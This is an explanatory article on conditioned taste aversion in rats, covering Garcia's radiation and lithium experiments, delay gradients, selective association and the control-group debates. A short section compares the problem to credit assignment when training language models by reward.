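# Taste Aversion and Delayed Credit: How Animals Blame the Right Meal, and Whether Model Training Could Use Similar Priors

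## Delayed consequences and the taste aversion experiment

Conditioned taste aversion is an animal's learned avoidance of a taste that came before an illness. Psychologists usually study it in rats. In a typical experiment, a rat that gets water for only 20 minutes a day drinks a sweet saccharin solution, a flavour new to it. Over the next few hours it eats its ordinary food, grooms, sleeps, and hears people and other rats moving about. An experimenter then exposes it to X-rays, which make it ill. A day later, given a choice of saccharin or plain water, it drinks mostly water. James Smith and David Roll ran an experiment like this in 1967, and Spector (2019) reports in *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday* that their rats showed some avoidance even with 12 hours between the drink and the X-rays.

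To avoid the right thing in future, the animal has to work out which of many earlier events made it ill. This task is called credit assignment, which means working out which earlier event or action caused a later good or bad outcome. Delay makes this hard because every event in the gap is a candidate cause. If the illness came two seconds after the first sip, few other events could explain it. After six hours, the candidates include every meal, smell and noise since the drink, and the drink is far from the most recent of them. A rat that has been sick only once also can't find the cause by counting, because counting works when the same events recur in different combinations, with illness after some combinations and not others.

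People are in the same position. American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015) gives the example of a diner who orders an unfamiliar dish at a familiar restaurant and is violently sick that night. The cause could be flu, a badly kept familiar food, or a cocktail that reacted with medication, but the diner will probably blame the new dish.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described how hard it is for a machine to assign credit in *Reinforcement and Reward*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. A machine that strengthens only what it did in the last few moments before a success can learn to solve only problems with short solutions. If it strengthens a longer stretch of its past, it also strengthens the bad moves it made along the way. A useful rule for assigning credit therefore has to cover a long enough period to include the cause,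 without crediting most of what happened in that period.

### What learning theorists held before 1966

Most learning theorists of the mid-twentieth century believed that animals use recency to identify what caused an outcome. A cue is any stimulus that could come to signal an outcome, such as a taste, a light or a sound (the papers call it the "conditioned stimulus"). The theorists held that animals could not learn without contiguity, meaning closeness in time between the cue and its outcome. In *From fringe to mainstream*, a history of the controversy, Gradowski traces this idea back to Locke and Hume and describes two beliefs that went with it, that the cue and the outcome had to occur together repeatedly and that any kind of cue would do.

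Studies that paired lights or sounds with food or electric shock had led researchers to expect little or no learning once the delay between cue and outcome exceeded a few seconds, according to American Scientist. These studies covered only a narrow range of cues and outcomes. Gradowski quotes Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who discovered conditioning, as saying that "any natural phenomenon chosen at will" could become a conditioned stimulus. In 1956 the learning researcher Gregory Kimble wrote, in a passage reproduced in a Macmillan psychology textbook, that an animal's responses can be conditioned "to any stimulus that the organism can perceive". Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, calls the wider research programme general-process learning theory. Its central claim was that the laws of learning are universal, so researchers could discover them by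 watching rats press levers or pigeons peck at keys.

These assumptions make credit assignment easy, because the outcome strengthens whatever came just before it and repetition eliminates coincidences. They also imply that a rat should be very bad at learning which foods are poisonous, since many toxins enter the body slowly during digestion and act well after the meal.

John Garcia, the psychologist whose experiments broke the doctrine, also thought that some of its best-known evidence was poor. *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, a lecture he published in 1981, criticizes a 1946 study by Guthrie and Horton. They put cats in a transparent box with a pole that opened a latch when a cat rubbed against it, and the cats rubbed it repeatedly. Guthrie and Horton concluded that each cat was repeating the last thing it had done before its release, while others thought that the immediate release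 had rewarded the rubbing. The experiment had no comparison group, but it stayed in textbooks for over 30 years, until Moore and Stuttard (1979) put cats in such a box with no escape and no reward. The cats still rubbed the pole, as pet cats do when their owners come home. Garcia had a personal grievance, because journals had been rejecting his own papers for lacking control groups. His example undermines one famous illustration of immediate reward but does not affect the evidence from experiments with lights, sounds and shocks.

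### From plastic bottles to saccharin

People who tried to poison rats had already seen them learn to avoid a food after a later illness. Charles Elton of the Bureau of Animal Population tested poisoned baits for the British war effort in the Second World War. The rats and mice often ate only a little, became very ill, recovered, and then refused the bait. Julian Rzóska, one of the investigators, suspected that the animals had blamed the base food that carried the poison. Looking back in 2005, Garcia credited much older observers in *Conditioned Taste Aversions*, including John Locke, who described such aversions in 1690.

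Garcia left graduate school at Berkeley in 1951 to study the effects of radiation on rats at the US Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory in San Francisco. According to Domjan, low doses had no major effect on a range of physiological and behavioural measures, except that the rats drank less. They did so only in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles. Their home cages had glass bottles, so either the place or the bottle could have explained the result. Garcia disliked the taste of coffee from plastic cups and suspected that the plastic had flavoured the water. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Why does your tummy hurt?*, he tested this informally by moving the plastic bottles to the home cages. The rats still avoided them, which suggested that the cause was the bottle, and probably its taste.

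Garcia, Kimeldorf and Koelling (1955), in *Conditioned aversion to saccharin resulting from exposure to gamma radiation*, then tested the idea with a flavour they chose themselves. They used six groups of rats, three of which drank saccharin solution and three tap water during a six-hour exposure. In each set of three, one group received a sham exposure, one received 30 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) of gamma rays and one received 57. Afterwards, the rats could choose between saccharin and tap water in their home cages.

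Rats normally much prefer saccharin at this concentration. The three groups that drank tap water kept that preference, as did the group that drank saccharin during a sham exposure. The two groups that drank saccharin during real radiation exposure developed an aversion to it. The aversion was stronger at the larger radiation dose and lasted more than four weeks after a single treatment.

*The use of ionizing radiation as a motivating stimulus*, a later review from the same laboratory, reports that a dose of 54 roentgens to the abdomen alone reduced the rats' preference for saccharin. The same dose to the head, chest or pelvis had no appreciable effect, and reducing the preference took 252 roentgens to those regions. This fits the idea that the rats were reacting mainly to a disturbance of the gut.

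The tap-water groups show that radiation does not turn rats against saccharin unless they drink it during exposure. The three researchers left a second result from these groups out of their text. By Garcia's account, the irradiated tap-water rats developed an aversion to water, which they had been drinking during exposure, so their preference for saccharin rose with the dose. Garcia wanted to report this, but Kimeldorf advised against it, arguing that reviewers would already find it hard to accept a saccharin aversion at such low doses. The preference was already near its ceiling, so it could rise only slightly.

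The 1955 experiment did not test a long delay. Gradowski writes that the rats learned "despite the delay between the taste and the onset of illness", but they drank during the exposure, and the experimenters neither set nor varied a gap. The experiment did challenge the need for repetition. Garcia and Kimeldorf were careful even about that, and in 1957 they described their results as "consistent with accepted concepts of conditioning". Garcia openly attacked the doctrine only in 1966, in one paper on delayed illness and another on selective association, the tendency to link some kinds of cue with some kinds of outcome more readily than others. *Science* and a leading psychology journal rejected both papers, which then appeared in the little-known *Psychonomic Science*.

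### The standard procedure and its two tests

American University's *Conditioned Taste Aversion Research*, a bibliography of the field, now lists nearly 4,000 papers. The general procedure, which Rabin and Hunt (1986), in *Mechanisms of Radiation-Induced Conditioned Taste Aversion Learning*, set out, is simple:

1. The experimenter limits the rat's water to a short period each day and waits until the rat has adapted to the schedule.
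2. On the conditioning day the bottle holds a new flavour, often saccharin or sucrose.
3. After the rat has drunk, the experimenter makes it ill, most often with an injection of lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. Rats in a comparison group drink the same flavour and receive harmless salt water.
4. On a later day the experimenter offers the flavour again and measures how much the rat drinks.

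Thirst ensures that the rat drinks a strange fluid promptly, so the experimenter knows when the taste occurred. The injection lets the experimenter choose when the illness begins. Because the injection, not the saccharin, makes the rat sick, the procedure measures what the rat blames for its illness, whatever the true cause.

Lithium has advantages over radiation for this purpose. It makes rats obviously ill, whereas the radiation doses typical in these studies have no apparent effect on a rat's free behaviour. The timing of lithium's effects is also clearer. Rabin and Hunt report that radiation can produce an aversion to a flavour that the rat first drinks up to six hours *after* exposure, with the strongest effect at about 90 minutes. Lithium does not do this under the same conditions. Radiation evidently causes some lasting change, which makes it hard to say when the outcome begins and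 ends.

The final step has two common tests. In a one-bottle test, the rat gets only the flavoured solution, and the experimenter records how much it drinks, sometimes as a percentage of what it drank on the conditioning day. A rat that drank 16 millilitres then and drinks 8 now scores 50 per cent. In a two-bottle test, the rat can choose between the flavoured solution and plain water. The usual measure is a preference score, which is the flavoured intake divided by the total intake. A rat that drinks 3 millilitres of saccharin solution and 17 of water scores 3/20, or 0.15, and a score of 0.5 means indifference. UCLA's *Conditioned Taste Aversion*, a short guide to the task, instead divides the intake of the new flavour by the intake of the familiar one, so indifference is a score of 1.

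The choice of test can change the conclusion. A thirsty rat with one bottle must either drink the suspect fluid or stay thirsty, and this conflict is itself stressful. Rabin and Hunt cite a one-bottle study of thirsty rats in which dexamethasone, a synthetic stress hormone, weakened a radiation-induced aversion. The drug had no effect in their own unpublished two-bottle test. They concluded that such hormones probably affect the conflict rather than the learning. They also consider the two-bottle preference score more sensitive when an aversion is weak, because it depends little on how much the rat drinks overall. Rats may favour one side of the cage, so Smith and Roll switched the bottles halfway through their 48-hour two-bottle test.

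Garcia rejected the claim that a one-bottle test is less sensitive than a two-bottle test. He argued that a rat compares fluids one after another with its tongue, and that with two bottles the rat controls the order and length of each sample, which can be a disadvantage. He also thought that the amount a rat drinks does not show whether it dislikes a flavour or treats it as a warning. A rat that meets a flavour it has learned to associate with illness gapes, retches and rubs its chin on the floor, which suggests that it now dislikes the taste. A rat that has learned to use a flavour as a warning of shock may drink just as little.

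### The same question for a language model

Engineers who train language models, the programs behind chatbots, face another form of the credit assignment problem. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on its internal settings. In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the model writes a complete response, called a trajectory, to a prompt, and a scorer gives it a single number, the outcome reward. The scorer may be a second model that predicts human preferences, a set of tests for computer code or a checker of mathematical answers, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The training program then adjusts the model's settings so that tokens in a trajectory that scored better than expected become more probable in similar contexts, and tokens in one that scored worse become less probable. The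 simplest methods apply the same signal to every token in the trajectory.

Learning from illness in rats and from reward in language models both require identifying which earlier events led to the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from one mathematics competition, and the reward depends only on whether the final answer was correct. The rat's candidate causes include events it had no part in, such as a noise or a smell, while the model's are the tokens it produced. The rat may also have to learn from one illness, whereas engineers can have the model attempt the same problem many times and compare the attempts.

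## How long the delay can be, and what shows it is real

A delay gradient is a curve showing how learning weakens as the gap between cue and outcome grows. To measure one for taste aversion, an experimenter gives several groups of rats the same flavour and the same illness, varies only the time between them, and plots the strength of the aversion against that time.

### The measurements

Garcia, Frank Ervin and Robert Koelling published one of the earliest of these experiments in 1966. Their rats drank saccharin solution and later received an injection of apomorphine, a drug that causes nausea. The aversion grew from the first pairing to the fourth. Garcia wrote in 1981 that delays of up to 30 minutes had little effect on the strength of the aversion. That was far longer than the few seconds most learning theorists allowed. Later authors often cite the 1966 paper, alongside one by Smith and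 Roll, for delays of up to 12 hours, but that figure comes from Smith and Roll. Spector knows of no earlier demonstration at 12 hours.

The same laboratory then repeated the experiment with a benefit instead of a harm. Rats on a diet without thiamine (vitamin B1) drank water sweetened with saccharin and received thiamine after various delays. They drank more of the saccharin water afterwards, and again a delay of 30 minutes made little difference.

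Smith and Roll (1967), in *Trace conditioning with X-rays as an aversive stimulus*, extended the delay much further. They gave different groups of rats 100 roentgens of X-rays 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours after the rats finished drinking saccharin, while control groups received a sham exposure. At 12 hours the difference from the control group was only on the edge of statistical significance. With sucrose, the longest delay that worked was about six hours. Nobody has explained this difference between the flavours, but Spector suspects that saccharin is a better warning because it tastes partly bitter at this concentration. Barnes (1978), in *Place of Delay and Interference in Long Delay Learning*, summarised the saccharin result more cautiously, as a strong aversion at delays of up to six hours.

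These figures depend on when radiation sickness begins, which is uncertain. In *Time course of radiation-induced taste aversion conditioning*, Carroll and Smith gave rats 100 roentgens of gamma rays and then let them drink saccharin. The rats began to drink noticeably less than sham-exposed animals about 90 minutes after exposure, and this timing did not change when the experimenters offered the saccharin later. If the drop marks the start of the sickness, the gap between drinking and sickness in Smith and Roll's 12-hour group was closer to 13.5 hours.

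In *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, Green and Rachlin (1976) spun rats on a turntable instead of using radiation or drugs. The rats learned to avoid saccharin they had drunk up to nine hours before being spun. In a second experiment, the number of rotations determined how strong the aversion was, so fast spinning for a short time worked as well as slow spinning for a long time. Motion sickness presumably begins soon after the spinning does, so there is less doubt about when the rats became sick than with radiation or drugs.

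*Effects of CS amount on conditioned taste aversion at different CS-US intervals* (Deutsch, 1978) reports a small experiment on how the size of a drink affects the aversion at different delays. Forty rats, in groups of five, drank either 1 or 10 millilitres of saccharin solution. Six groups received lithium 30 minutes, three hours or nine hours after they began to drink, and two control groups received harmless salt water. Two days later Deutsch offered all the rats saccharin in a single bottle. Every lithium group drank less than its control group, except the one that had drunk 10 millilitres and received lithium nine hours later. The size of the drink made no difference at 30 minutes, but at three and nine hours the larger drink produced a weaker aversion.

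The longest delays at which these experimenters found an aversion are below, along with Barnes's account of the result of an experiment Samuel Revusky published in 1968.

| Study | Taste | Cause of illness | Longest delay with an aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Roll | Saccharin | X-rays | 12 hours (marginal) |
| Smith and Roll | Sucrose | X-rays | About 6 hours |
| Revusky | Sucrose | X-rays | 4 hours |
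| Green and Rachlin | Saccharin | Rotation | 9 hours |
| Deutsch | Saccharin, 1 ml | Lithium | 9 hours (longest tested) |
| Deutsch | Saccharin, 10 ml | Lithium | 3 hours |

All of these rats were well past infancy. In *Aversion learning in 5-day-old rats*, the pups learned when the gap was 30 minutes but not when it was 60.

### The 24-hour claim

Some textbooks put the limit at 24 hours. The figure probably comes from a 1973 paper in which Etscorn and Stephens reported taste aversions when illness came 24 hours after the taste.

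A larger experiment from the same year suggests otherwise. For the master's thesis *The Combined Effects of Dosage Level and CS-UCS Interval on the Formation*, Andrews (1973) divided 160 rats among 20 combinations of delay and dose. Each rat drank saccharin and received salt water through a stomach tube 0.5, 1.5, 4.5, 13.5 or 24 hours later. One of the four salt concentrations matched the body's and served as the control, and the other three were strong enough to make a rat ill. All three produced aversions at 0.5, 1.5 and 4.5 hours, but none produced a significant aversion at 13.5 or 24 hours.

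The strongest salt solution gave the strongest and longest-lasting aversions, but it did not extend the limit on the delay. The 24-hour figure could still be right, because Andrews might have missed a faint aversion. Each group had only eight rats, and the rats were thirsty when tested, so they might have drunk a flavour they mildly distrusted. But Smith and Roll's result was already marginal at 12 hours. The evidence supports clear learning at six hours and often at nine, with 12 near the limit. One positive report at 24 hours is too little to support a general rule.

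The aversion also doesn't seem to be strongest when illness follows the taste immediately, as it should be if closeness in time were what mattered. Andrews found about the same aversion at half an hour as at four and a half hours. Schafe and colleagues reported in 1995 that rats learned less well when taste and illness came together, or nearly together, than when the gap was longer. The aversion therefore seems to start weak, strengthen as the delay grows, and stay roughly level for some hours before it declines, though no single experiment here traced the whole curve.

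### Whether an aftertaste fills the gap

Theorists who wanted to keep the rule of contiguity could argue that the flavour lingered in the mouth or returned from the stomach, so the rat was still tasting it when the illness began. Bitterman argued along these lines in 1975. On this view, the rat learns to dislike the aftertaste, and the dislike spreads to the drink.

Andrews gave physiological reasons to doubt that rats still taste the drink hours later. Rats cannot vomit, so the drink cannot come back up. Six hours after a rat drinks sucrose, the stomach has digested it, leaving only a slight rise in blood sugar that the rat could hardly taste. Rats have also learned aversions to a small amount of dilute hydrochloric acid, too little to noticeably change the acidity of the stomach, which already contains the same acid.

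These arguments make an aftertaste unlikely, but they don't test for one. Marvin Nachman did so in 1970 by using a cue that cannot linger, the temperature of the drink. Rats that fell ill some time after drinking hot or cold water learned to avoid water at that temperature, although the water must have reached body temperature soon after they swallowed it. In their review *Taste aversion learning despite long delays*, Kwok and Boakes (2015) consider this the most compelling evidence against the aftertaste account. It shows that a rat can link an illness to a cue that has left no trace in its body, though a trace might still help when the cue is a flavour.

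In 1969, Paul Rozin showed that rats can learn, over a delay, to avoid one concentration of a substance and not another. The aftertaste would be a poor guide to how strong the drink had been, because a strong taste eventually fades to the strength of a weaker one. To avoid the right concentration, the rat needs to remember what it drank.

In another test, rats that already knew either saccharin or anise drank solutions of both, one after the other, and then received apomorphine. They developed an aversion to the new flavour, whichever it was and whether it came first or second. The experimenters concluded that the long delays depend on processes in the brain and cannot be due to a lingering taste. This is weaker evidence than Nachman's, because both flavours could have lingered and the rats, tasting the two together, could have blamed the unfamiliar one. The result does rule out a simple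 version of the aftertaste explanation, in which rats blame the more recent flavour because its trace is fresher.

Deutsch's experiment with small and large drinks also counts against the objection. Ten millilitres of saccharin solution should leave more residue than one, and the rats took an average of 23 minutes to drink it rather than one. Both differences should have strengthened the aversion, yet the rats that drank more had a weaker aversion at three and nine hours. Part of this may have nothing to do with the illness, since among rats that were never poisoned, those that had drunk 10 millilitres also drank more saccharin at the test. But nothing in the data suggests that a larger residue lets rats learn over a longer delay. Schafe's finding about very short delays is equally hard to reconcile with the objection, because any aftertaste would be strongest then.

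Critics also suggested that the aversion involves no learned link with the taste, because illness alone can make a rat wary of anything new. Garcia describes an experiment by Miller and Domjan in which rats given lithium, without a taste beforehand, liked a new sweet flavour less 35 minutes later. Six hours later the effect had gone. Experimenters who wait a day or more before the test avoid most of this problem, and Garcia reports that rats first tested a month after their illness showed no apparent loss of aversion. Mitchell, Scott and Mitchell proposed in 1977 that a rat is suspicious of a new flavour at first, that the suspicion normally fades, and that illness only interrupts the fading. Kwok and Boakes answer that this could explain aversions only to flavours that rats strongly distrust at first, and most experiments use weak saccharin or sucrose solutions, which rats readily drink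 the first time.

### How other learning copes with delay

Kwok and Boakes write that in most other forms of learning an animal typically acquires no association between two events more than a minute apart. Even within that minute, cues the experimenter did not intend can help the animal learn. Andrews cites studies from the 1950s in which rats kept pressing a lever for food that arrived five or ten seconds later. They did so when they stayed turned towards the lever during the wait, so their posture may have helped them link the press to the food.

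Early studies of delayed reward gave very different results. The psychologist Perin noted that in one experiment rats learned to dig through sawdust for food as quickly with a 30-second delay as with none, and that in another a five-minute delay did not slow the learning of a maze. The usual explanation, which Barnes traces to Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence, was that the rats had learned to associate something about the apparatus with food. If a rat waits in a box where it has often eaten, the sight of the box rewards it at once. After work by Grice and Perkins in the late 1940s, most researchers considered it proven that learning needs an immediate reward, either food itself or a signal for food.

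That claim was too strong. Critchfield and Lattal trained inexperienced rats to break a light beam near the ceiling at the back of a chamber. Rats seldom make this movement by chance, and there was no lever to see or feel. Food came only after a 30-second delay. Each rat's rate of beam-breaking rose from near zero, whether or not a tone sounded immediately after the movement.

Smell gives a closer comparison, because the outcome is still illness. Claire Palmerino, Kenneth Rusiniak and Garcia (1980) tested 28 groups of rats and found that rats learned to avoid an odour when illness followed immediately, but not when it followed 30 minutes later. When the odour was presented with a taste and later tested alone, a two-hour delay made no difference. Illness as the outcome is therefore not enough for learning over long delays; the cue must also be a taste, or have been presented with one.

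Rats also appear able to use an event from long ago when it helps them in a task. If an experimenter leaves food at the end of a runway on every other trial, rats learn to run faster on the trials with food, and their only clue is the outcome of the previous trial. Barnes reports that Capaldi and Spivey obtained such learning in 1964 with up to 24 hours between trials. The rat uses its memory of one outcome to predict the next, which is a different problem from working out which action produced a reward.

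### The T-maze and the marking account

Bow Tong Lett, at Memorial University of Newfoundland, claimed in 1973 that rats could solve that second problem over long delays as well. She used a T-maze, in which a rat leaves a start box and chooses between a left and a right end box. She lifted the rat out as soon as it had chosen and let it spend the delay in its home cage. Then she returned it to the start box, where it found a reward only if it had chosen the correct side. She expected this to work because events in the home cage would compete less for the credit.

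One hour is a safer figure for Lett's longest delay than the 24 hours Kwok and Boakes give. Her later paper, *Long delay learning in the T-maze* (Lett, 1977), puts the longest at one hour. Barnes, whose thesis Lett supervised, gives one to eight minutes for the 1973 experiments and one hour for a 1975 experiment. The 24-hour figure may come from an early report of Lett's data, which Kwok and Boakes were discussing, or from confusion with the runway experiments.

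Her 1977 experiments used shorter delays. In the first, 30 rats made one choice a day for 90 days, with a one-minute delay before a sugar-water reward. Those rewarded in the start box learned whichever side was correct. Those rewarded in the home cage learned only when the correct side was the right, which the rats preferred anyway. In the second, 40 rats received their reward in the home cage after 0, 15, 60 or 120 seconds. All four groups improved over 100 days, the two short-delay groups most. Lett admitted that this result was awkward for her, because a rat fed in its home cage should credit something that happened there. She suggested that the rats might have linked the maze with the food because the experimenter was present at both.

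Even if all of this is right, the learning is much slower than taste aversion. Lett's rats needed dozens of trials with a delay of a minute or two, whereas a rat can learn to avoid a drink after a single illness that comes hours later.

Other researchers doubted Lett's result. In 1976 William Roberts reported that he had failed to replicate visual discrimination learning with a one-minute delay. But Denny (1974) had found learning with delays of one and a half to two minutes in a maze like Lett's, so the effect had some support outside her laboratory. Barnes added further support from within her laboratory by training 36 rats with a one-minute delay. Rats that waited in their home cages learned, those that waited in the start box did not, and those that waited in a separate chamber resembling the start box had intermediate results.

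In 1979, Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas proposed a different explanation, which they called marking. They argued that a striking event right after a choice, such as being picked up in Lett's procedure, marks the choice in the rat's memory and makes the rat more likely to recall it when food arrives later. If so, the home cage should matter little. As this explanation predicts, they reported that a light or a burst of noise right after the choice worked as well as being picked up.

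Critchfield and Lattal's tone, sounded right after the response, was also a marking event, and rats learned without it at a delay of 30 seconds. Marking may therefore help a rat learn over a delay, but it isn't necessary when the delay is short. Barnes's results are also hard to explain by marking alone. In Lett's maze, one-way doors kept a rat from walking back to the start box. Barnes's rats that waited in the start box did not learn, but if the maze was of the same kind, someone must have carried them there immediately after they chose, which would also have marked the choice.

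## Why the taste is blamed and the light is not

The delay experiments show that a rat can connect a drink with an illness that comes hours later, but not why it blames the drink and ignores the lights, sounds and surroundings that came with it. Tastes might be more salient (stronger or more noticeable) to rats, and animals learn more easily about salient cues whatever outcome follows. Or the effect might be sensitisation, a temporary wariness of new tastes that illness alone can cause.

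If association is selective, the advantage instead comes from the pairing of taste with illness, and a rat that suffers some other outcome may learn more readily about a light than about a taste. Testing for selective association therefore takes at least two kinds of cue and two kinds of outcome.

### The bright-noisy water experiment

Garcia and Koelling (1966) ran the first such test, reported in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*. Thirsty rats licked flavoured water from a spout, and each lick switched on a light and a clicking sound. The experimenters called the water "tasty" for its flavour and "bright-noisy" for the light and clicks. Each lick therefore delivered both cues at the same moment.

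Garcia and Koelling exposed groups of 10 rats to one of four outcomes: illness from X-rays, illness from lithium chloride, an immediate electric shock to the feet, or a delayed shock. Lithium chloride tastes salty, so the rats in that condition drank the poison as the flavour, and ordinary salt replaced it at the test. After several pairings, the experimenters tested the cues separately, using plain water with the light and clicks, and flavoured water without them.

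The results crossed over:

| Cue | After illness | After shock |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Strong avoidance | Little or none |
| Light and clicks | Little or none | Strong avoidance |

Garcia and Koelling concluded that the kind of outcome determines which stimuli an animal uses as cues. Garcia and his colleagues found the same pattern with food in 1968. Hungry rats ate pellets that differed in size or taste. After shock they avoided pellets of a particular size, and after illness they avoided a particular taste.

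### What a crossed result rules out

Suppose that each cue has one fixed salience, each outcome has one fixed strength, and avoidance is the product of the two. In an invented example, taste has a salience of 3 and light a salience of 1, while illness has a strength of 2 and shock a strength of 1. Avoidance of the taste is then 6 after illness and 3 after shock, and avoidance of the light is 2 after illness and 1 after shock. The animal avoids the taste three times as much as the light after either outcome. Changing the strength of the outcomes does not alter that ratio, because the strength multiplies both cues equally.

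The conclusion holds for any rule in which a more salient cue produces more avoidance, not only for multiplication. Under any such rule, rats should avoid the same cue more after either outcome. Garcia and Koelling's rats avoided the taste more than the light after illness, and the light more than the taste after shock, so no single ranking of the cues fits. An imprecise test can't explain this reversal either. If rats drank almost nothing, for example, the test might hide a difference between the cues, but would not reverse it.

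Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Domjan considers it a bigger problem for general theories of learning than the long delays. The pattern is harder to dismiss as an oddity of taste aversion than learning over hours is, because it involves shock as well as illness. If it shows that rats are especially ready to connect tastes with illness, it also shows that they are especially ready to connect sights and sounds with pain.

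Illness and shock also differ in timing, since shock is sudden and brief while illness builds up slowly and lasts. Rats might connect tastes with any slow, lasting outcome, whether it affects the gut or the skin. The rats that received delayed shock are evidence against this, because they too avoided the light and clicks. Garcia adds that several researchers tried to imitate illness by changing where on the body they applied the shock and how its intensity varied over time, and that the selectivity remained.

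Bowman (1976) tested the same idea with a quick internal outcome. He fitted rats with a stomach balloon and paired its inflation with drinking a flavoured solution. The inflation began within seconds and lasted only minutes, but the rats still avoided the flavour in a two-bottle test. A taste aversion therefore doesn't require a slow, lasting outcome.

### The missing control groups

Every rat in the 1966 and 1968 experiments received its cues paired with an outcome. The experimenters had no group to show how much the rats would have drunk if they had learned nothing, and no group that received the shock or illness without the pairing, to show whether the outcome alone changed how the rats reacted to the cues. By Garcia's account, some of the journal reviewers who rejected the 1966 paper complained of too many treatments and others of too few.

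The best-known critic was M. E. Bitterman, who attacked the whole field in a 1975 review for *Science*, "The Comparative Analysis of Learning". In an exchange of letters the next year, he objected that illness alone might have put the rats off saccharin, and shock alone might have made them fear a buzzer. Garcia replied that his 1955 experiment had included the right comparison, the irradiated rats that drank plain water. That answers the objection for taste and illness, but not for lights, sounds and shock, which the 1955 experiment did not include.

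Domjan and Wilson had already repeated the crossed design in 1972, with a comparison group that received injections of harmless salt water. They delivered the liquid into each rat's mouth through an implanted tube, so the rat didn't have to lick, and each rat experienced only one cue, either saccharin or a tone. The crossed result appeared again. This did not satisfy Bitterman, and Domjan thought at the time that Bitterman was being unreasonable.

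He changed his mind after reading a 1976 review by Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland. They suggested that shock might make a rat especially attentive to sights and sounds, while illness might make it especially attentive to tastes. This selective sensitisation could produce a crossed result even if the rat remembered no connection between cue and outcome. A comparison with rats injected with salt water can't detect this effect, because those rats have been neither ill nor shocked.

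### Sensitisation is real but brief

In 1981, Miller and Domjan reported finding this effect. In one experiment, they let rats drink from a spout that triggered either a light or a noise until the rats were used to that cue. They then shocked the rats and offered them two spouts, one for each cue. The rats avoided the unfamiliar cue when the shock came immediately before the test, but not when it came five minutes earlier. The wariness of new tastes that they found after lithium lasted longer, but it was also temporary.

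Another experiment tested how shock and illness each changed rats' reactions to both kinds of cue. Shock made rats warier of lights and sounds but not of saccharin, and illness made them warier of saccharin but not of lights and sounds. Rescorla and Holland were therefore right to suspect that an outcome could change a rat's reactions selectively. Garcia saw the finding as support for his own view. He argued that a rat that can connect a taste with an illness hours later, after a single episode, should also become wary of new tastes when it feels ill and has no earlier taste to blame.

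Such brief sensitisation fades long before a test held days later, but it could still have influenced experiments with several closely spaced training trials, because the shock or illness on one trial could change what the rat attended to on the next. By 1981 only three published papers had shown the full crossed result, and all three had used several trials. Miller and Domjan therefore repeated the experiment with a single pairing and got the same result.

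A single pairing still left open the possibility that a rat's earlier shock or illness affected its behaviour at the test. Miller and Domjan's answer, which followed a design that Rescorla and Holland had recommended, was to give both outcomes to every trained rat and to pair the cue with only one of them. They used six groups:

| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 | Avoidance of the cue on day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
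| 1 | Light, then lithium | Shock | None |
| 2 | Light, then shock | Lithium | Almost complete |
| 3 | Light, then salt water | Salt water | Comparison group |
| 4 | Saccharin, then lithium | Shock | Almost complete |
| 5 | Saccharin, then shock | Lithium | None |
| 6 | Saccharin, then salt water | Salt water | Comparison group |

On days 3 to 5 the rats spent time in the apparatus without shock or illness, so any fear of the apparatus itself would fade. On day 6 each rat could drink from a spout that produced its cue or from one that gave plain water.

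The rats in groups 4 and 5 had all tasted saccharin once, been ill once and been shocked once. If illness in general put rats off saccharin, both groups should have avoided it, but only the rats that became ill straight after drinking it did. The same reasoning applies to the light in groups 1 and 2. The difference must come from which outcome followed the cue, so the rats had learned an association.

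Miller and Domjan ran three experiments that equated the outcomes in this way, and Miller published two more in 1984. Rescorla wrote in 1988 that later work had put the phenomenon "on sound ground", citing these experiments, but he still raised sensitisation as a possible explanation. As late as 2006, Bitterman called some of the field's procedures "terribly crude" because the experimenter doesn't control exactly when food in the gut or a poison takes effect. This is a fair criticism of measurements of delay, but imprecise timing would not make rats avoid lights after shock and tastes after illness.

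### Whether the rat learns about the light but doesn't show it

All of these experiments measured drinking. A rat might learn that a light precedes illness but show it in some other behaviour. Miller tested this in 1984 by removing the spout and recording how long the rats stayed near the place where it had been. Rats that had been ill avoided the place if the spout had given them a taste, but not if it had switched on a light. Rats that had been shocked avoided it only if the spout had switched on a light.

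He then infused saccharin into the rats' mouths instead of using a spout, and played pulses of noise at other times. After shock, the noise made rats rear up less often and freeze. After illness, the taste made them gape, wipe their chins and shake their heads. Shocked rats did not react this way to the taste, and rats that had been ill did not freeze at the noise.

Schachtman, Kasprow and Miller (1984), in *Reminder treatments do not alleviate cue-to-consequence deficits*, tested whether rats had learned to link a tone with illness but failed to show it. (The Miller here is Ralph Miller, who had no part in the experiments above.) In other studies, rats that seemed to have learned nothing had shown learning after a brief reminder of the cue or the outcome. Schachtman and colleagues sounded a tone for 30 seconds before injecting rats with lithium and kept it on for 30 minutes afterwards, while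 the rats were visibly ill. Two days later, they played the tone again to some rats in a different box and gave others another lithium injection. They tested the rats two days after that.

Rats that had tasted sucrose before the lithium drank an average of 1.2 millilitres of sucrose solution at the test. Rats that had heard the tone before the lithium and had no reminder drank 17 millilitres, and the tone did not noticeably slow their licking. Neither reminder changed this. In five further experiments, the researchers tried a pulsing tone, a louder tone, a longer tone before the injection, a tone that sounded only when the rat licked, and plain water at the test, but found no sign of a connection between the tone and the illness.

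Schachtman and colleagues tentatively concluded that the rats had never learned the connection. Most groups had only four to six rats, so they could have missed a faint effect. They also deliberately gave each rat only one pairing, because the difference between tastes and sounds shrinks with repetition.

### Aversions to sounds, sights and places

In Garcia and Koelling's experiment, the rats always met the taste and the light together during training. Larsen and Hyde (1977) pointed out in *A comparison of learned aversions to gustatory and exteroceptive cues in rats* that such a design can show only which cue the rat prefers to use, not whether it would learn about the light if the light alone predicted illness.

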